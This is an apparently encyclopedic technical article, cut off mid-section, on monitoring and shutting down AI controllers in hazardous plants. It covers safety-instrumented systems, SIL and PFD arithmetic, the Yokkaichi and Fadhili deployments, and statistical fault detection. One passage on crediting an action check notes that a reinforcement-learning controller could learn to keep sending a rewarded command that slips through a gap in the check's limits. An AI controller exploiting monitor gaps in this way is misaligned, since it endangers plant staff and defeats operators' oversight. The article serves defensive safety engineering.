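# Runtime monitoring and emergency shutdown for AI-controlled industrial plants

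## How hazardous plants are controlled and protected, and what AI controllers do in them

In an AI-controlled industrial plant, such as a chemical works or gas plant, a learned model sets valves or sets targets for ordinary automation while the plant runs. This model, called the AI controller, may be a policy learned by trial and error in a simulator or a language model of the kind behind chatbots. Runtime monitoring means watching the controller and the plant around it during operation, in addition to any earlier testing. If monitoring and correction are not enough, an emergency shutdown closes valves and stops machines to bring the plant to a safe state, a condition that the plant can hold and in which the hazard is absent.

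Hazardous industries have long kept the automation that runs a plant separate from the equipment that shuts it down, a practice that predates AI controllers. The shutdown equipment, called the safety-instrumented system (SIS), is the obvious standard for judging any device meant to restrain an AI controller.

### From the control loop to the containment wall

Take a vessel whose gas pressure should stay near a target value. A transmitter measures the pressure, a controller compares the measurement with the target, called the setpoint, and a valve opens or closes by a calculated amount. This is a control loop. Most loops use PID control, which adds up three terms:

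u = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·de/dt

Here e is the error, or gap between setpoint and measurement, and u is the signal to the valve. The three constants determine how strongly the loop reacts to the present error, the accumulated error, and the error's rate of change. A large plant has hundreds of loops. Together with their screens and start-up sequences, they form the basic process control system, which usually runs on a distributed control system (DCS), a network of industrial computers. Many plants add advanced process control (APC), a program that uses a mathematical model to predict the plant's response and adjusts the loops' setpoints accordingly. These systems run continuously, and on most days they are enough to control the plant.

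If something blocks the pipe downstream and the pressure climbs faster than the loop can correct it, an alarm sounds in the control room at a first threshold. An operator then has to work out the cause and act, perhaps by cutting the feed or switching a loop to manual. Under the UK Health and Safety Executive's guidance *Control systems*, alarms do not normally count as safety-related equipment. They are useful because the shutdown system does not have to act if the operator responds promptly.

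If the pressure keeps rising to a second, higher threshold, the safety instrumented system (SIS) acts automatically. *Safety Instrumented Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026) defines an SIS as a system that uses electrical, electronic or programmable technology to detect and respond to hazardous events in order to achieve or maintain a safe state. It has sensors, a logic solver (the computer or relay circuit that compares the reading with the limit) and final elements, usually shutdown valves. Each protective task, such as closing the feed valve at high pressure, is called a safety function. An event that requires a safety function to act is a demand, and the automatic shutdown that follows is a trip. Engineers express a safety function's reliability as a probability of failure on demand, which they sort into bands called safety integrity levels.

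In HSE's usage, a trip reacts to a plant that has already left its safe limits, and it should normally stay in force until somebody resets it. An interlock blocks a dangerous command before it takes effect, for instance by preventing one valve from opening while another is open, and it releases by itself when the condition clears. Many engineers call both of them interlocks.

A big site has more than one SIS. According to Lundteigen, the process shutdown system usually acts first in a pressure upset. It closes valves and stops rotating machines on the affected unit but leaves the electricity on. If it fails or acts too slowly, staff activate the emergency shutdown system, which covers the whole facility and cuts the main power, partly because live electrical equipment can ignite escaping gas. A fire-and-gas system with its own detectors can trigger the emergency shutdown automatically. It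 also starts fire pumps and closes ventilation dampers. When the event begins with a leak from a cracked pipe, the fire-and-gas and emergency shutdown systems act before the process shutdown system.

Plants back up their electronic protection with devices that need no electronics. A relief valve opens when the pressure inside a vessel overcomes a spring, and sends the gas to a flare or another place where it does less harm. A bund is a wall around a tank that only limits how far liquid spreads after it has spilled.

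The layers of protection are useful only if they fail separately. Lundteigen asks for separate sensors, logic and final elements in each system, because a fault in one shared logic solver could disable process shutdown, emergency shutdown and fire detection at once. In practice, though, two systems may share a shutdown valve if each has its own solenoid to operate it. HSE notes that ordinary control equipment is not a safety system, but its failures can increase the demands on the safety system, and the designers of that system have to account for them. In the plants described below, an AI controller is part of ordinary control, so a malfunction in it leaves the SIS intact but may increase the demands on it.

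### The Tennessee Eastman process

Few companies will let researchers disrupt a working plant, so much of the research uses a simulated one. In 1993, James Downs and Ernest Vogel of the Eastman company published the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated plant, as a test problem for control engineers. They based it on a real process and labelled the chemicals A to H to hide their identities. The plant makes two liquid products, G and H, from gases.

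The plant has three main vessels. In the reactor, the gases combine and give off heat, which cooling water carries away. Vapour leaves the reactor, passes through a condenser and enters the separator, where liquid collects at the bottom. A purge line removes some of the remaining gas so that inert gas and by-product do not accumulate, and a compressor sends the rest back to the reactor. The liquid flows to the stripper, a column in which fresh feed gas drives out leftover reactants. The finished product leaves from the base of the stripper. Because gas is recycled, a disturbance in one vessel soon affects the others.

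The reactor normally runs near 2,700 kPa gauge (pressure above that of the surrounding air) and 120 °C. The plant shuts down if the reactor pressure exceeds 3,000 kPa gauge or the reactor temperature exceeds 175 °C, and there are also limits on the liquid levels in all three vessels. The literature calls these limits interlocks, while HSE calls them trips. Without control, the process is unstable and eventually reaches one of them.

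*Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026), a study from the Saudi chemical company SABIC, simulates five disturbances that the ordinary control loops cannot handle, including a change in the composition of the feed. Alhazmi ran each one with three different patterns of measurement noise, and in all 15 runs the loops let the reactor pressure rise to the interlock. A conventional controller with extra logic for such cases kept the plant running every time, so all the trips were avoidable. The simulation stops at the interlock, so studies that use it do not capture the stresses that a shutdown puts on a real plant.

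### Four degrees of authority

How much harm an AI system can do depends first on what its output connects to. In the least direct arrangement, the system only advises operators. The German company Evonik Oxeno, for example, has models at Marl and Antwerp that recommend operating conditions within seconds. Operators review the recommendations before they adjust anything, according to Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations*. Evonik's researchers associate an advisory dashboard of this kind with a 6% fall in average daily steam use at one distillation process.

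At the second degree, the AI system writes setpoints, and the control loops beneath it still move the valves. Advanced process control (APC) has written setpoints this way for years, but here a learned model calculates them. At the third degree, the model moves the valves itself, with no loop in between. Yokogawa (2022), a press release from the Japanese automation company, distinguishes all three uses and reserves the term "autonomous control" for the third.

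In the fourth degree, the model is part of the safety function and determines whether the plant trips. The published accounts of the plants below give no sign that any of them uses a model this way. Errors here are much more serious than those of a model that advises, writes setpoints or moves valves, because they can stop the SIS from meeting a demand rather than only creating one.

This ranking only roughly tracks risk, because it also matters how much of the plant a model can affect. A model that moves two valves on one column within fixed bounds may be able to do less damage than one that can't move valves but is allowed to cut production across a whole plant. Projects also move from one degree to another. Chemical Processing's *What Does It Take to Deploy Autonomous Control in a Chemical Plant?* reports that Evonik and Siemens plan to begin in advisory mode and then move to closed-loop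 action within set boundaries.

### How each kind of controller arrives at an action

A reinforcement-learning controller is, once training is over, a function from measurements to valve positions. Training produces the function by repetition in a simulator. At each step the simulator supplies the state of the plant, the algorithm tries an action, the simulator computes what follows, and a reward function turns the result into a number. The algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected total

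E[ Σ γᵗ·rₜ ]

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. For a distillation column the reward might be

r = −a·|L − L*| − b·S − c·Q

with L the liquid level, L* its target, S the steam flow and Q the amount of off-grade product. (This is an illustration; Yokogawa's announcements do not give the formula it used.) The weights a, b and c settle the trade between a steady level and a low steam bill. Takamitsu Matsubara of the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, who helped to develop Yokogawa's algorithm, calls the design of the reward function the key to the method. The remark has a less comfortable side. If engineers leave a hazard out of both the simulator and the reward, nothing in training steers the policy away from it.

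Yokogawa's algorithm is called Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming, or FKDPP. "Factorial" means that it splits the choice of action among the valves, so it need not search every combination of positions. "Kernel" means that it estimates the value of a state from its similarity to states sampled in training. "Dynamic policy programming" is a method that limits how much the policy changes in each update. According to Matsubara, the algorithm needs only a limited number of trials, even with many sensors and valves.

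A language-model supervisor works differently, and so far has run mostly in simulation. In Alhazmi's design, the ordinary control loops keep running the Tennessee Eastman plant, and software calls the model only when an alarm starts or a periodic check is due. The software first condenses the measurements into a summary of active alarms, the distance to each limit, the projected time to reach it, and recent trends. The model may test a candidate action in a forward simulation. It then returns one diagnosis from a list of twelve and one action from a short menu. It can change a setpoint within limits, switch on a protective component that engineers have prepared, run an approved procedure, do nothing, or begin an orderly shutdown. The menu has no command for moving a valve directly.

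A separate program checks the model's proposed action against fixed limits. If the action would change a setpoint or the control configuration, the program also checks it against a further simulation of the next six hours. It can send a faulty proposal back once for revision. In one run, the reactor-pressure alarm triggered the model 2.9 hours into the episode and the action took effect three minutes later, which is slow for a pressure loop but acceptable for a supervisor above one. With the strongest setting Alhazmi tested, the plant stayed within its limits in all 39 simulated episodes. Real plants have been slower to give AI this role. Karthik Gopalakrishnan of Yokogawa says in Control Global's *AI algorithm helps optimize AGR, and save amine, steam and power* that users can take recommendations from generative AI, "though not yet for closed-loop control".

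### Yokkaichi

The best-documented real case is a distillation column at Yokkaichi in Japan. It purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, by separating it from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. JSR owned the column until April 2022, when the business became ENEOS Materials. Neither PID nor APC had been able to control two of the column's valves. These valves control the liquid level and the use of waste heat in place of fresh steam, both of which rain or snow could upset. Operators therefore reset the valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura in *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (Control Global, 2026), an article sponsored by Yokogawa. Such manual control is common. *AI Enables Industrial Autonomous Operations*, a Yokogawa conference abstract by van der Bijl, cites expert estimates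 that up to 30% of process control loops run in manual mode.

The project began in August 2020 with a subsidy from Japan's industry ministry. Engineers built a simulator of the plant and trained FKDPP on it. They compared the model's behaviour with live data and past operating data, including data from periods when problems had occurred. They also asked veteran operators whether its instructions satisfied them. Sakura said the team went back to training when the behaviour was hard to explain. For six months after that, operators reviewed the model's valve settings and typed the ones they accepted into the DCS.

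The model was given control of the valves only after that. According to Sakura, it ran them for 35 days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022, without a manual takeover or off-grade product. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant staff recalls several phone calls during those weeks from operators asking whether they could stop the AI, because it was doing things with the valves that they had not thought of. As far as anyone has reported, the controller was working correctly at the time. This complicates the design of a monitor, because the unfamiliar valve movements worried experienced people but were not a sign of a fault.

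After a maintenance stop, the test continued for most of a year, while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C. Yokogawa (2023) announced the system's formal adoption on 30 March 2023. By 2026 the system had been in use for more than four years without problems related to the model, according to Sakura. The system holds the column level within ±5% of target, and the staff would like ±2%.

The 40% reduction in steam use and the corresponding reduction in carbon dioxide are the companies' own figures. According to a footnote in the 2023 announcement, the baseline is the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level under manual control, not the plant's total steam use. The claim of robustness also needs careful reading. According to the same announcement, one AI model remained in use after the plant was modified during the maintenance stop, but Yokogawa's later customer story describes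 a new, more stable version starting up in April 2022, just after a stop. "The same model" may mean the same basic design with adjustments. If so, the record shows that engineers could successfully update the controller, which is weaker evidence of robustness than if it had needed no update.

### Fadhili, and a standard product

The second deployment is larger and much less documented. At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several coordinated FKDPP agents control acid gas removal. In this step, an amine solution washes hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide out of natural gas, and steam then regenerates the solution. Hydrogen sulphide is highly poisonous, so the setting is dangerous. Yokogawa (2025) describes training the agents in a simulator, evaluating them, and introducing them in three phases that ended with autonomous control of the unit's core process. The company reports 10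 to 15% less amine and steam use, about 5% less power use and far fewer manual interventions. It calls these results initial, and the deployment is still under detailed evaluation.

Yokogawa says it connected the agents to its CENTUM VP control system to use the existing plant's safety functions. *AI agency*, an article in the trade magazine Engineer Live, makes the stronger claim that the safety and interlock functions "remained fully intact". This is plausible, but the wording is the magazine's.

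Yokogawa has since announced a version of CENTUM with AI functions as standard, on sale from 19 November 2026 (*「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売*, 2026, press release in Japanese). *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (Le Fil IA, 2026), an article that AI agents wrote and published without human review, adds that the AI block runs inside the field controller that executes the ordinary loops, and that operators follow it on their usual screens as they would a PID loop. If that is right, the AI controller now shares hardware with the basic process control system, and a fault in that hardware could affect both at once. The usual case for an SIS on separate equipment would therefore still apply.

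The evidence for all these plants comes from the seller and its customers. The two technical papers Yokogawa cites for FKDPP, from 2018 and 2020, are about a simulated vinyl acetate process, and neither covers the Yokkaichi column or Fadhili.

### What is public about the fallback

According to the outline the companies have published for Yokkaichi, rule-based limits constrain the model's actions, the DCS alarms and interlocks stay active, and operators can stop the AI and return to conventional operation. Sakura said the key principle was that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier." Yokogawa's 2022 release also lists "planned responses" to malfunctions of the AI system, and Chemical Processing mentions fallback procedures.

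None of these accounts specifies the values of the rule-based limits, whether any device detects a malfunction and hands over control automatically, or where the two valves go when the AI stops (to their last position, to a preset one, or wherever an operator puts them). Yokogawa's announcement about Fadhili refers to existing safety functions but does not otherwise describe a fallback.

The missing details about the "return to conventional operation" matter at Yokkaichi because the company chose this column for having two valves that conventional automation could not manage. Unless engineers have since built an automatic substitute, a person would again have to adjust both valves every 15 minutes, starting from whatever state the AI has left the column in.

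## How reliable a shutdown function must be

A shutdown valve may stay open for years without having to close. Control room staff cannot tell by looking at it whether it would still close, so engineers can only give a probability that it will.

### Functions, demands and levels

The process industry's standard for safety-instrumented systems is IEC 61511, an adaptation of IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety equipment. Both standards use the full term "safety-instrumented function" for a safety function, which includes the whole chain from transmitter to valve. Strictly, a demand arises only from a hazardous situation. Spurious trips and routine tests also close the valve, but Lundteigen notes that they do not count as demands.

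The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the average probability, between two proof tests, that the shutdown function is in a dangerous failed state. Lundteigen (2026), in *Reliability and Safety Analysis*, notes that it can also be read as the fraction of time the function is unavailable. With a PFD of 0.01, the plant lacks this protection for an average of about three and a half days a year, without anyone knowing when.

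A safety integrity level (SIL) is one of four discrete levels that specify how reliable a function has to be. The level belongs to the function and not to the SIS as a whole. A logic solver with a SIL 3 certificate therefore doesn't turn every function that runs on it into a SIL 3 function, because the transmitter and the valve count too. These are the bands in IEC 61508:

| Level | PFD (low demand) | Risk reduction factor (1/PFD) | Dangerous failures per hour (high or continuous demand) |
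|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A device that fails on more than one demand in ten is too unreliable to count as a safety function. At the other end, hardly anyone could collect enough evidence to support a probability of failure on demand (PFD) below 10⁻⁵.

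### Wear and mistakes

IEC 61511 distinguishes two kinds of failure by their cause. A random hardware failure comes from physical degradation, such as corrosion or fatigue, and happens at an unpredictable time. A systematic failure comes from an existing fault in the design, the software, the installation or a procedure. It recurs whenever the same conditions occur, until somebody removes the fault. Lundteigen's example is a smoke detector that works perfectly but may never detect smoke because it is in the wrong place.

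The PFD formula covers random hardware failures, but engineers who estimate failure rates from plant records also count systematic failures that were not fully corrected. Lundteigen expects systematic faults to contribute more than random ones in operation, while manufacturers leave them out of their published rates. For systematic failures not counted in the PFD, the standards set rules on how people specify, program, review and test the function. These rules get stricter at each higher SIL, and a function must meet them as well as the PFD target to qualify for its SIL.

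The distinction matters for any learned component. A neural network does not wear out, but if it gives the wrong output for a certain combination of temperature and flow, it will do so again whenever that combination recurs, unless somebody retrains it, so the error is systematic.

### Deriving the PFD of one channel

The hardware failures that matter most in this calculation are dangerous undetected ones, which stay hidden until a proof test or a real demand. Their rate is written λ. Safe failures can be left out because they trip the plant unnecessarily, which costs money but leaves the protection working. Self-diagnostics catch some dangerous failures immediately, and these matter little if repair is quick. In one of Lundteigen's examples, detected dangerous failures occur three times as often as undetected ones, but with repair in eight hours they add only 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ to a PFD of about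 4.4 × 10⁻³.

Take a single channel that works just after a test and fails at a constant rate λ. The probability that it has failed by time t is

F(t) = 1 − e^(−λt) ≈ λt

where the approximation is good as long as λt stays well below 0.1. The probability climbs in a nearly straight line from zero to λτ, where τ is the time between tests, and the next test and repair bring it back to zero. Since a demand may come at any moment, the average over the interval is what counts:

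PFD = (1/τ)·∫₀^τ λt dt = λτ/2

The factor of one half arises because a failure between two tests stays hidden, on average, for half the interval.

If λ is 10⁻⁶ per hour (one failure in about 114 years) and the channel is tested yearly, so that τ is 8,760 hours, the PFD is 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2 = 4.4 × 10⁻³. The channel would fail on about one demand in 228, which puts it in the SIL 2 band.

The derivation assumes that the test finds every hidden failure. Real tests miss some, because a crew can test one valve but may not be able to rehearse a shutdown of the whole plant at full load. Suppose the yearly test finds 90% of the failures and the other 10% stay hidden until somebody replaces the equipment after ten years. The PFD is then 0.9 × 0.0044 + 0.1 × 0.044 = 0.0083, almost twice the 0.0044 that a perfect test would give.

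### Redundancy and voting

Designers can install several channels and let them vote. In a one-out-of-two arrangement (written 1oo2), either channel alone can trip the plant. A 2oo2 arrangement requires both, and 2oo3 requires any two of three. With the same failure rate and yearly tests, and with channels that fail independently, the results are:

| Voting | PFD formula | PFD | Dangerous failures that disable it | False signals that trip the plant |
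|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | λτ/2 | 4.4 × 10⁻³ | 1 | 1 |
| 1oo2 | (λτ)²/3 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 | 1 |
| 2oo2 | λτ | 8.8 × 10⁻³ | 1 | 2 |
| 2oo3 | (λτ)² | 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 | 2 |

A second channel can make the shutdown function less reliable. With 2oo2 voting, either device can block the trip, so the PFD doubles, although the plant has fewer spurious trips. 2oo3 voting lowers the PFD less than 1oo2 does, but a single false signal doesn't cause a trip.

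The PFD of a complete function is the sum of the PFDs of its sensors, logic and final elements, provided these are small. Lundteigen gives an example with three transmitters voting 2oo3, one logic solver and two valves voting 1oo2. The transmitters contribute 0.8 × 10⁻⁴, the logic solver 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ and the valves 2.3 × 10⁻⁴, for a total of 7.5 × 10⁻⁴. The single logic solver accounts for more than half the total even though it has the lowest failure rate of the three types of device. Lundteigen labels this total SIL 2, but by the table it is in the SIL 3 band. Including failures that hit redundant devices together raises it to 2.2 × 10⁻³, which is in the SIL 2 band.

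### How the controller changes the hazard

The PFD describes the shutdown function. How often people and equipment come to harm also depends on how often the plant needs that function:

hazard frequency = demand rate × PFD

If other independent layers back up the first, their failure probabilities are multiplied in as well. In an example from Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a tank's outlet valve closes unexpectedly once a year, the shutdown function has a PFD of 0.01, and a relief valve fails one time in ten. The tank then exceeds its safe pressure, and may burst, once in 1,000 years.

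Now put an AI controller on a plant protected by the single channel above. Under the old controls the plant produced 0.1 demands a year, or one in ten years. The AI controller earns its reward by running nearer the limits, where production is better. In the Tennessee Eastman plant, for instance, the reactor normally runs 300 kPa below its trip pressure, and a controller that halved that margin would turn some harmless disturbances into trips. Suppose demands rise to 0.5 a year. (The rates are assumed for illustration.)

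- Before: 0.1 × 0.0044 = 0.00044 hazardous events a year, one in about 2,300 years.
- After: 0.5 × 0.0044 = 0.0022 a year, one in about 460 years.

The hazard has risen fivefold, but the SIS is unchanged. Its PFD, test records and SIL are the same as before, so an audit of the shutdown system alone would find nothing wrong. If the company tolerates one such event in 1,000 years, the plant met that target before the increase and now misses it.

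To restore the old hazard frequency, the company would need a PFD of 0.00088, which is in the SIL 3 band. It could achieve this by testing every ten weeks instead of every year, though a full test of a shutdown valve may require a shutdown. Moving the valve through a fifth of its travel disturbs production less but finds only some of the hidden failures. Keeping the controller further from the limits may be cheaper than either kind of test.

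An AI controller that holds the plant steadier than people did would reduce demands on the shutdown function, and the hazard would fall in proportion. Whether the controller increases or reduces demands is an empirical question about each plant, and comparing the number of demands before and after it took over would help considerably to answer it.

### Where the formula stops working

The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is meant for low-demand mode, in which demands come no more than once a year on average. Lundteigen describes the one-year limit as debated and perhaps somewhat pragmatic. A function with more frequent demands is in high-demand mode, and one that keeps the plant safe as part of normal operation is in continuous mode. For high-demand and continuous modes, the standards use the frequency of dangerous failures per hour.

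This is because the formula assumes that a failure stays undetected until the next test. When demands are frequent, a demand usually exposes the failure first, and an accident results. At ten demands a year, multiplying the demand rate by the PFD gives 0.044 hazardous events a year for the channel above. But the channel has only 0.0088 dangerous failures a year, and if staff repair it after each missed demand, each failure can cause at most one event. The calculated rate is therefore five times the maximum possible.

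If D is the demand rate, and demands arrive at random, a count that stops at the first missed demand gives

hazard frequency = λ·[1 − (1 − e^(−Dτ))/(Dτ)]

which is close to D·λτ/2 when demands are rare and levels off at λ when they are frequent. For the AI example it yields 0.00042 and 0.0019 events a year, so the rise is strictly about 4.4-fold rather than fivefold. The simple product errs on the safe side.

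A shutdown function that moves from low-demand to high-demand mode can also drop one SIL. With λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour and yearly tests, the single channel is SIL 2 in low-demand mode. In high-demand mode the same failure rate gives only SIL 1, and more frequent testing doesn't help, because the next demand comes too soon for a test to find the fault first.

### What a control system may claim

When a company sets out to show that its plant is safe, IEC 61511 limits how rarely it can assume the basic process control system causes problems, and how often it can assume the system catches problems that start elsewhere. These limits apply to the AI controllers at Yokkaichi and Fadhili, which are part of the basic process control system.

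The first restriction limits how rarely a control system can be assumed to cause demands on the shutdown function. For a control system not built to the SIS rules, the minimum that engineers usually quote from the standard is 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, or one in about eleven years. This is the weak end of the SIL 1 band, so assuming a lower rate would mean claiming the performance of a safety function without having done the work. Even an AI controller with an excellent record therefore cannot be assumed to cause fewer than 0.088 demands a year through its own failures, and the 0.1 in the example was already near that minimum. An unproven controller may well cause more.

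The second restriction applies when the control system serves as a protection layer, for instance when one loop opens a vent because another has let the pressure rise. According to the consultant Angela Summers in Control Global's *Latest IEC 61511 second edition updates*, the 2016 edition allows the control system at most two protection layers with a combined risk reduction of 100. O'Reilly's *The 2016 Version of IEC 61511* adds that the limit drops to one layer if the control system itself started the event. The explanatory report IEC (2020) places these limits in clause 9, which covers the allocation of safety functions to protection layers. The clause also sets extra requirements for anyone who claims a total risk reduction above 10,000 from instrumented safeguards.

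Lundteigen teaches a stricter rule in her version of layer of protection analysis, the method companies use to add up such credits. The control system gets credit for reducing risk by at most a factor of 10, and gets none if the event began in it. The 2016 rule and hers are compatible if the one permitted layer is in a part of the control system that the original failure leaves intact, which the analyst would have to show.

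These limits are still in force, although a search for the standard now turns up a 2026 edition. IEC (2026) lists "IEC 61511:2026 SER" as a discounted pack of existing documents: the main part from 2016 with its 2017 amendment, and companion parts dated 2016 to 2020. VDE Verlag's *IEC 61511:2026 SER* (2026) is dated June but has the same page count (1,411) as the February pack in Standards.ie's *IEC 61511:2026 SER* (2026), so it too appears to contain no new text. The parent standard, IEC 61508, is being revised. Voting on a new Part 2 closes on 13 November 2026, according to Genorma's *IEC 61508-2 ED3*, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the full third edition.

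### What credit an AI monitor could earn

Until late 2025, protective functions below SIL 1 had no agreed standard, only guidelines and company habits. The International Society of Automation then issued ANSI/ISA-84.91.03. According to Processing Magazine's *ISA-84.91.03*, it covers instrumented protective functions that provide a risk reduction of 10 or less and are not designed as SIS. The standard requires a company that relies on such a function to identify it as protective, control changes to it, manage bypasses, test it and keep records. Compliance is voluntary, but the committee expects accident investigators to use the standard as a benchmark. Summers, who co-chaired the committee, recalls accidents in which the failed function was an ordinary interlock that staff had bypassed or managed badly.

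The article does not discuss AI, but its description seems to fit an action check that compares each of the AI controller's commands with fixed limits. Staff can put the limits under change control, log every bypass and test the check by sending it forbidden commands. Even then, they could claim at most a factor of 10.

That may be enough for the plant with 0.5 demands a year. Suppose 0.4 of those demands come from the AI controller's commands and 0.1 from other causes, such as blocked pipes. A check that stops nine in ten bad commands leaves 0.04 + 0.1 = 0.14 demands a year, and the hazard falls from 0.0022 to 0.0006 events a year. A perfect check would reduce it to 0.00044, because checking commands doesn't prevent demands from other causes. The ceiling of 10 therefore makes very little difference at this plant, and whether the check deserves any credit at all matters much more.

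The check could lose its credit for a tenfold risk reduction in several ways. If it runs on the same hardware as the AI controller, one fault may disable both, so the analyst can hardly treat them as separate. If the control system also contains a fallback controller, the one-layer limit means that the analyst cannot credit both the check and the fallback with a factor of 10 against an event that the AI controller started. If the AI controller proposes one dangerous action a week and the check stops nine in ten, the SIS would still face about five demands a year, although it was designed for at most one. The nine-in-ten figure also assumes that the misses are scattered. If the check's limits have a gap, the same bad command gets through every time, and a controller that has learned that this command increases its reward may keep sending it.

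A monitor that only raises an alarm is harder to credit with risk reduction, because the protection then depends on an operator's response. A monitor that is itself a learned model is harder still to credit. Testing it on known cases shows that it handles those cases, but does not restore it to as-new condition the way a proof test can restore a valve. Gathering enough operating experience would also take a long time. Lundteigen cites the certification company Exida, which suggests that 30 million operating hours across at least ten applications is sufficient field experience for a safety device. The Yokkaichi controller has run on one column for roughly four years, or 35,000 hours. Lundteigen also warns that a software upgrade can invalidate the hours already collected, and retraining would presumably count as an upgrade. A company that wanted to claim a risk reduction factor of more than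 10 for such a monitor would be putting AI inside a safety function, and would have to meet the full SIS rules.

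## Detecting a malfunction while the controller runs

An engineer who doubts a PID loop's valve command can check it by putting the error into the controller's formula. A learned policy has no such formula, so engineers have to define its malfunctions by results. An AI controller malfunctions when its commands, given the true state of the plant, fail to do what its designers specified, such as returning the reactor pressure to target within half an hour. This definition is hard to apply during operation because a monitor has only readings and commands, and the same readings can have very different causes.

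### One pressure rise, four causes

Suppose an AI controller runs the Tennessee Eastman reactor, and the pressure reading climbs from 2,700 to 2,800 kPa gauge over ten minutes. An automatic shutdown triggers at 3,000 kPa.

A component may have broken. If the pressure transmitter has drifted, the true pressure is still 2,700, and the controller is purging good gas in response to a false reading. If the purge valve has stuck, the pressure really is rising, and the valve doesn't move when the controller correctly commands it to open.

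A malfunction may be a systematic failure, in which the model produces a wrong output although everything works as built. For example, the sensors are accurate and the conditions are ordinary, but at a particular combination of temperature and flow, the policy closes the purge valve when it should open it.

The plant may be outside the operating envelope, the range of conditions for which engineers designed, trained and tested the controller. For example, the feed gas may contain more inert gas than it did in any training run. The controller may still work correctly, but its test results are no longer evidence that it will.

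The controller may also be working correctly. A surge of feed may have raised the pressure, and the controller may have already opened the purge valve. In that case, the reading will peak at 2,800 and come back down.

A technician should replace the transmitter or free the valve, and engineers should retrain the faulty policy. With the unfamiliar feed, the operator may want to return to known conditions or hand over to a simpler controller. The right response to the feed surge is to do nothing, because a monitor that disconnected the controller mid-recovery could itself cause the trip. The Yokkaichi operators who asked whether they could stop the AI were in a similar position.

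### What a monitor can watch

The simplest checks are on the controller's inputs. A reading is suspect if it is outside the physically possible range, changes faster than conditions in the vessel could, or stops fluctuating, which usually means the transmitter has frozen. Readings can also contradict each other. Mass that enters the plant must leave it or accumulate, so if the feeds add up to 50 tonnes an hour, the outgoing streams add up to 46, and the levels and pressures are steady, 4 tonnes an hour are missing. If each total is accurate to 1%, measurement error explains only about 0.7 tonnes an hour of the gap, so either a flow meter is wrong or the plant is leaking.

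Plausible inputs can still differ from the model's training data. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, distinguishes data drift, in which the inputs move away from the training data, from concept drift, in which the relation between inputs and correct answers changes. A new feed supplier would cause data drift. An ageing catalyst can cause concept drift, because the same temperature and flow give less product. The correct answer is rarely available during operation, so monitors use drift as a proxy for error. Some also use the model's estimate of its own uncertainty, which may be wrong.

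An output monitor checks for commands that change too fast, valves that stay fully open or shut (saturation), and valves that keep reversing (oscillation). Saturation should trigger an alarm even when the command is correct. If the cooling valve is already fully open on a hot afternoon, for example, the controller can't respond if the temperature rises further. Oscillation can come from a bad control policy or a sticking valve.

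Finally, a monitor can compare the plant's response with a prediction. For example, a process model might predict that pressure will fall by 20 kPa in the five minutes after the controller signals the purge valve to open. If the pressure doesn't change, the likely cause is a stuck valve, a faulty transmitter or an outside disturbance. Of the four kinds of check, this one tests most directly whether a command had its intended effect. It loses much of its value if the prediction comes from the simulator in which the controller was trained, because an error in that simulator would affect both the controller and the prediction.

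### Three statistics and a small case

Plants have hundreds of sensors, and many of them move together. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few directions in which normal readings vary most. Let x be the vector of current readings, each expressed as a number of standard deviations from its normal value. The columns of P are the directions that the engineer keeps, and the diagonal matrix Λ holds the variance along each of them. Hotelling's T-squared measures how far the plant has moved along the usual directions:

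T² = xᵀ·P·Λ⁻¹·Pᵀ·x

The squared prediction error (SPE, also called Q) measures how far the readings have departed from the usual pattern:

SPE = ‖x − P·Pᵀ·x‖²

With A directions and n samples from normal operation, the alarm limit for T² is A(n² − 1)/(n(n − A)) times the upper critical value of the F distribution with A and n − A degrees of freedom at the chosen false-alarm probability. According to *Multi-PCA based Fault Detection Model Combined with Prior knowledge of HVAC* (2019), faults usually show up in SPE, while T² mostly reflects changes in normal operation. Because one can exceed its limit when the other does not, the paper's detector combines them into a single index.

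Take just two readings, the reactor pressure and the separator pressure, each with a standard deviation of 10 kPa and a correlation of 0.9 (assumed figures). The main direction is "both rise together", with variance 1.9, and the remaining variance is 0.1. The formulas reduce to

T² = (x₁ + x₂)²/3.8 and SPE = (x₁ − x₂)²/2

For a false-alarm probability of 0.1% and a large n, the limits are 10.8 for T² and 1.08 for SPE.

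- The reactor transmitter drifts upward by 20 kPa and the separator reading stays put, so x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0. T² is 1.05, well below its limit, but SPE is 2.0 and raises the alarm. A simple limit of three standard deviations on each reading would have missed the drift.
- Both pressures really rise by 40 kPa, so x₁ = x₂ = 4. SPE is zero, and T² is 16.8 and raises the alarm.

The SPE alarm points to a sensor. The T² alarm shows only that the pressure has risen, which is equally consistent with a stuck purge valve, a wrong command, unfamiliar feed or a surge the controller is already correcting.

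Both statistics use one moment's readings and ignore the history, so they are poor at finding slow drift. A cumulative-sum test (CUSUM) adds up small deviations:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − k), with an alarm when S > h

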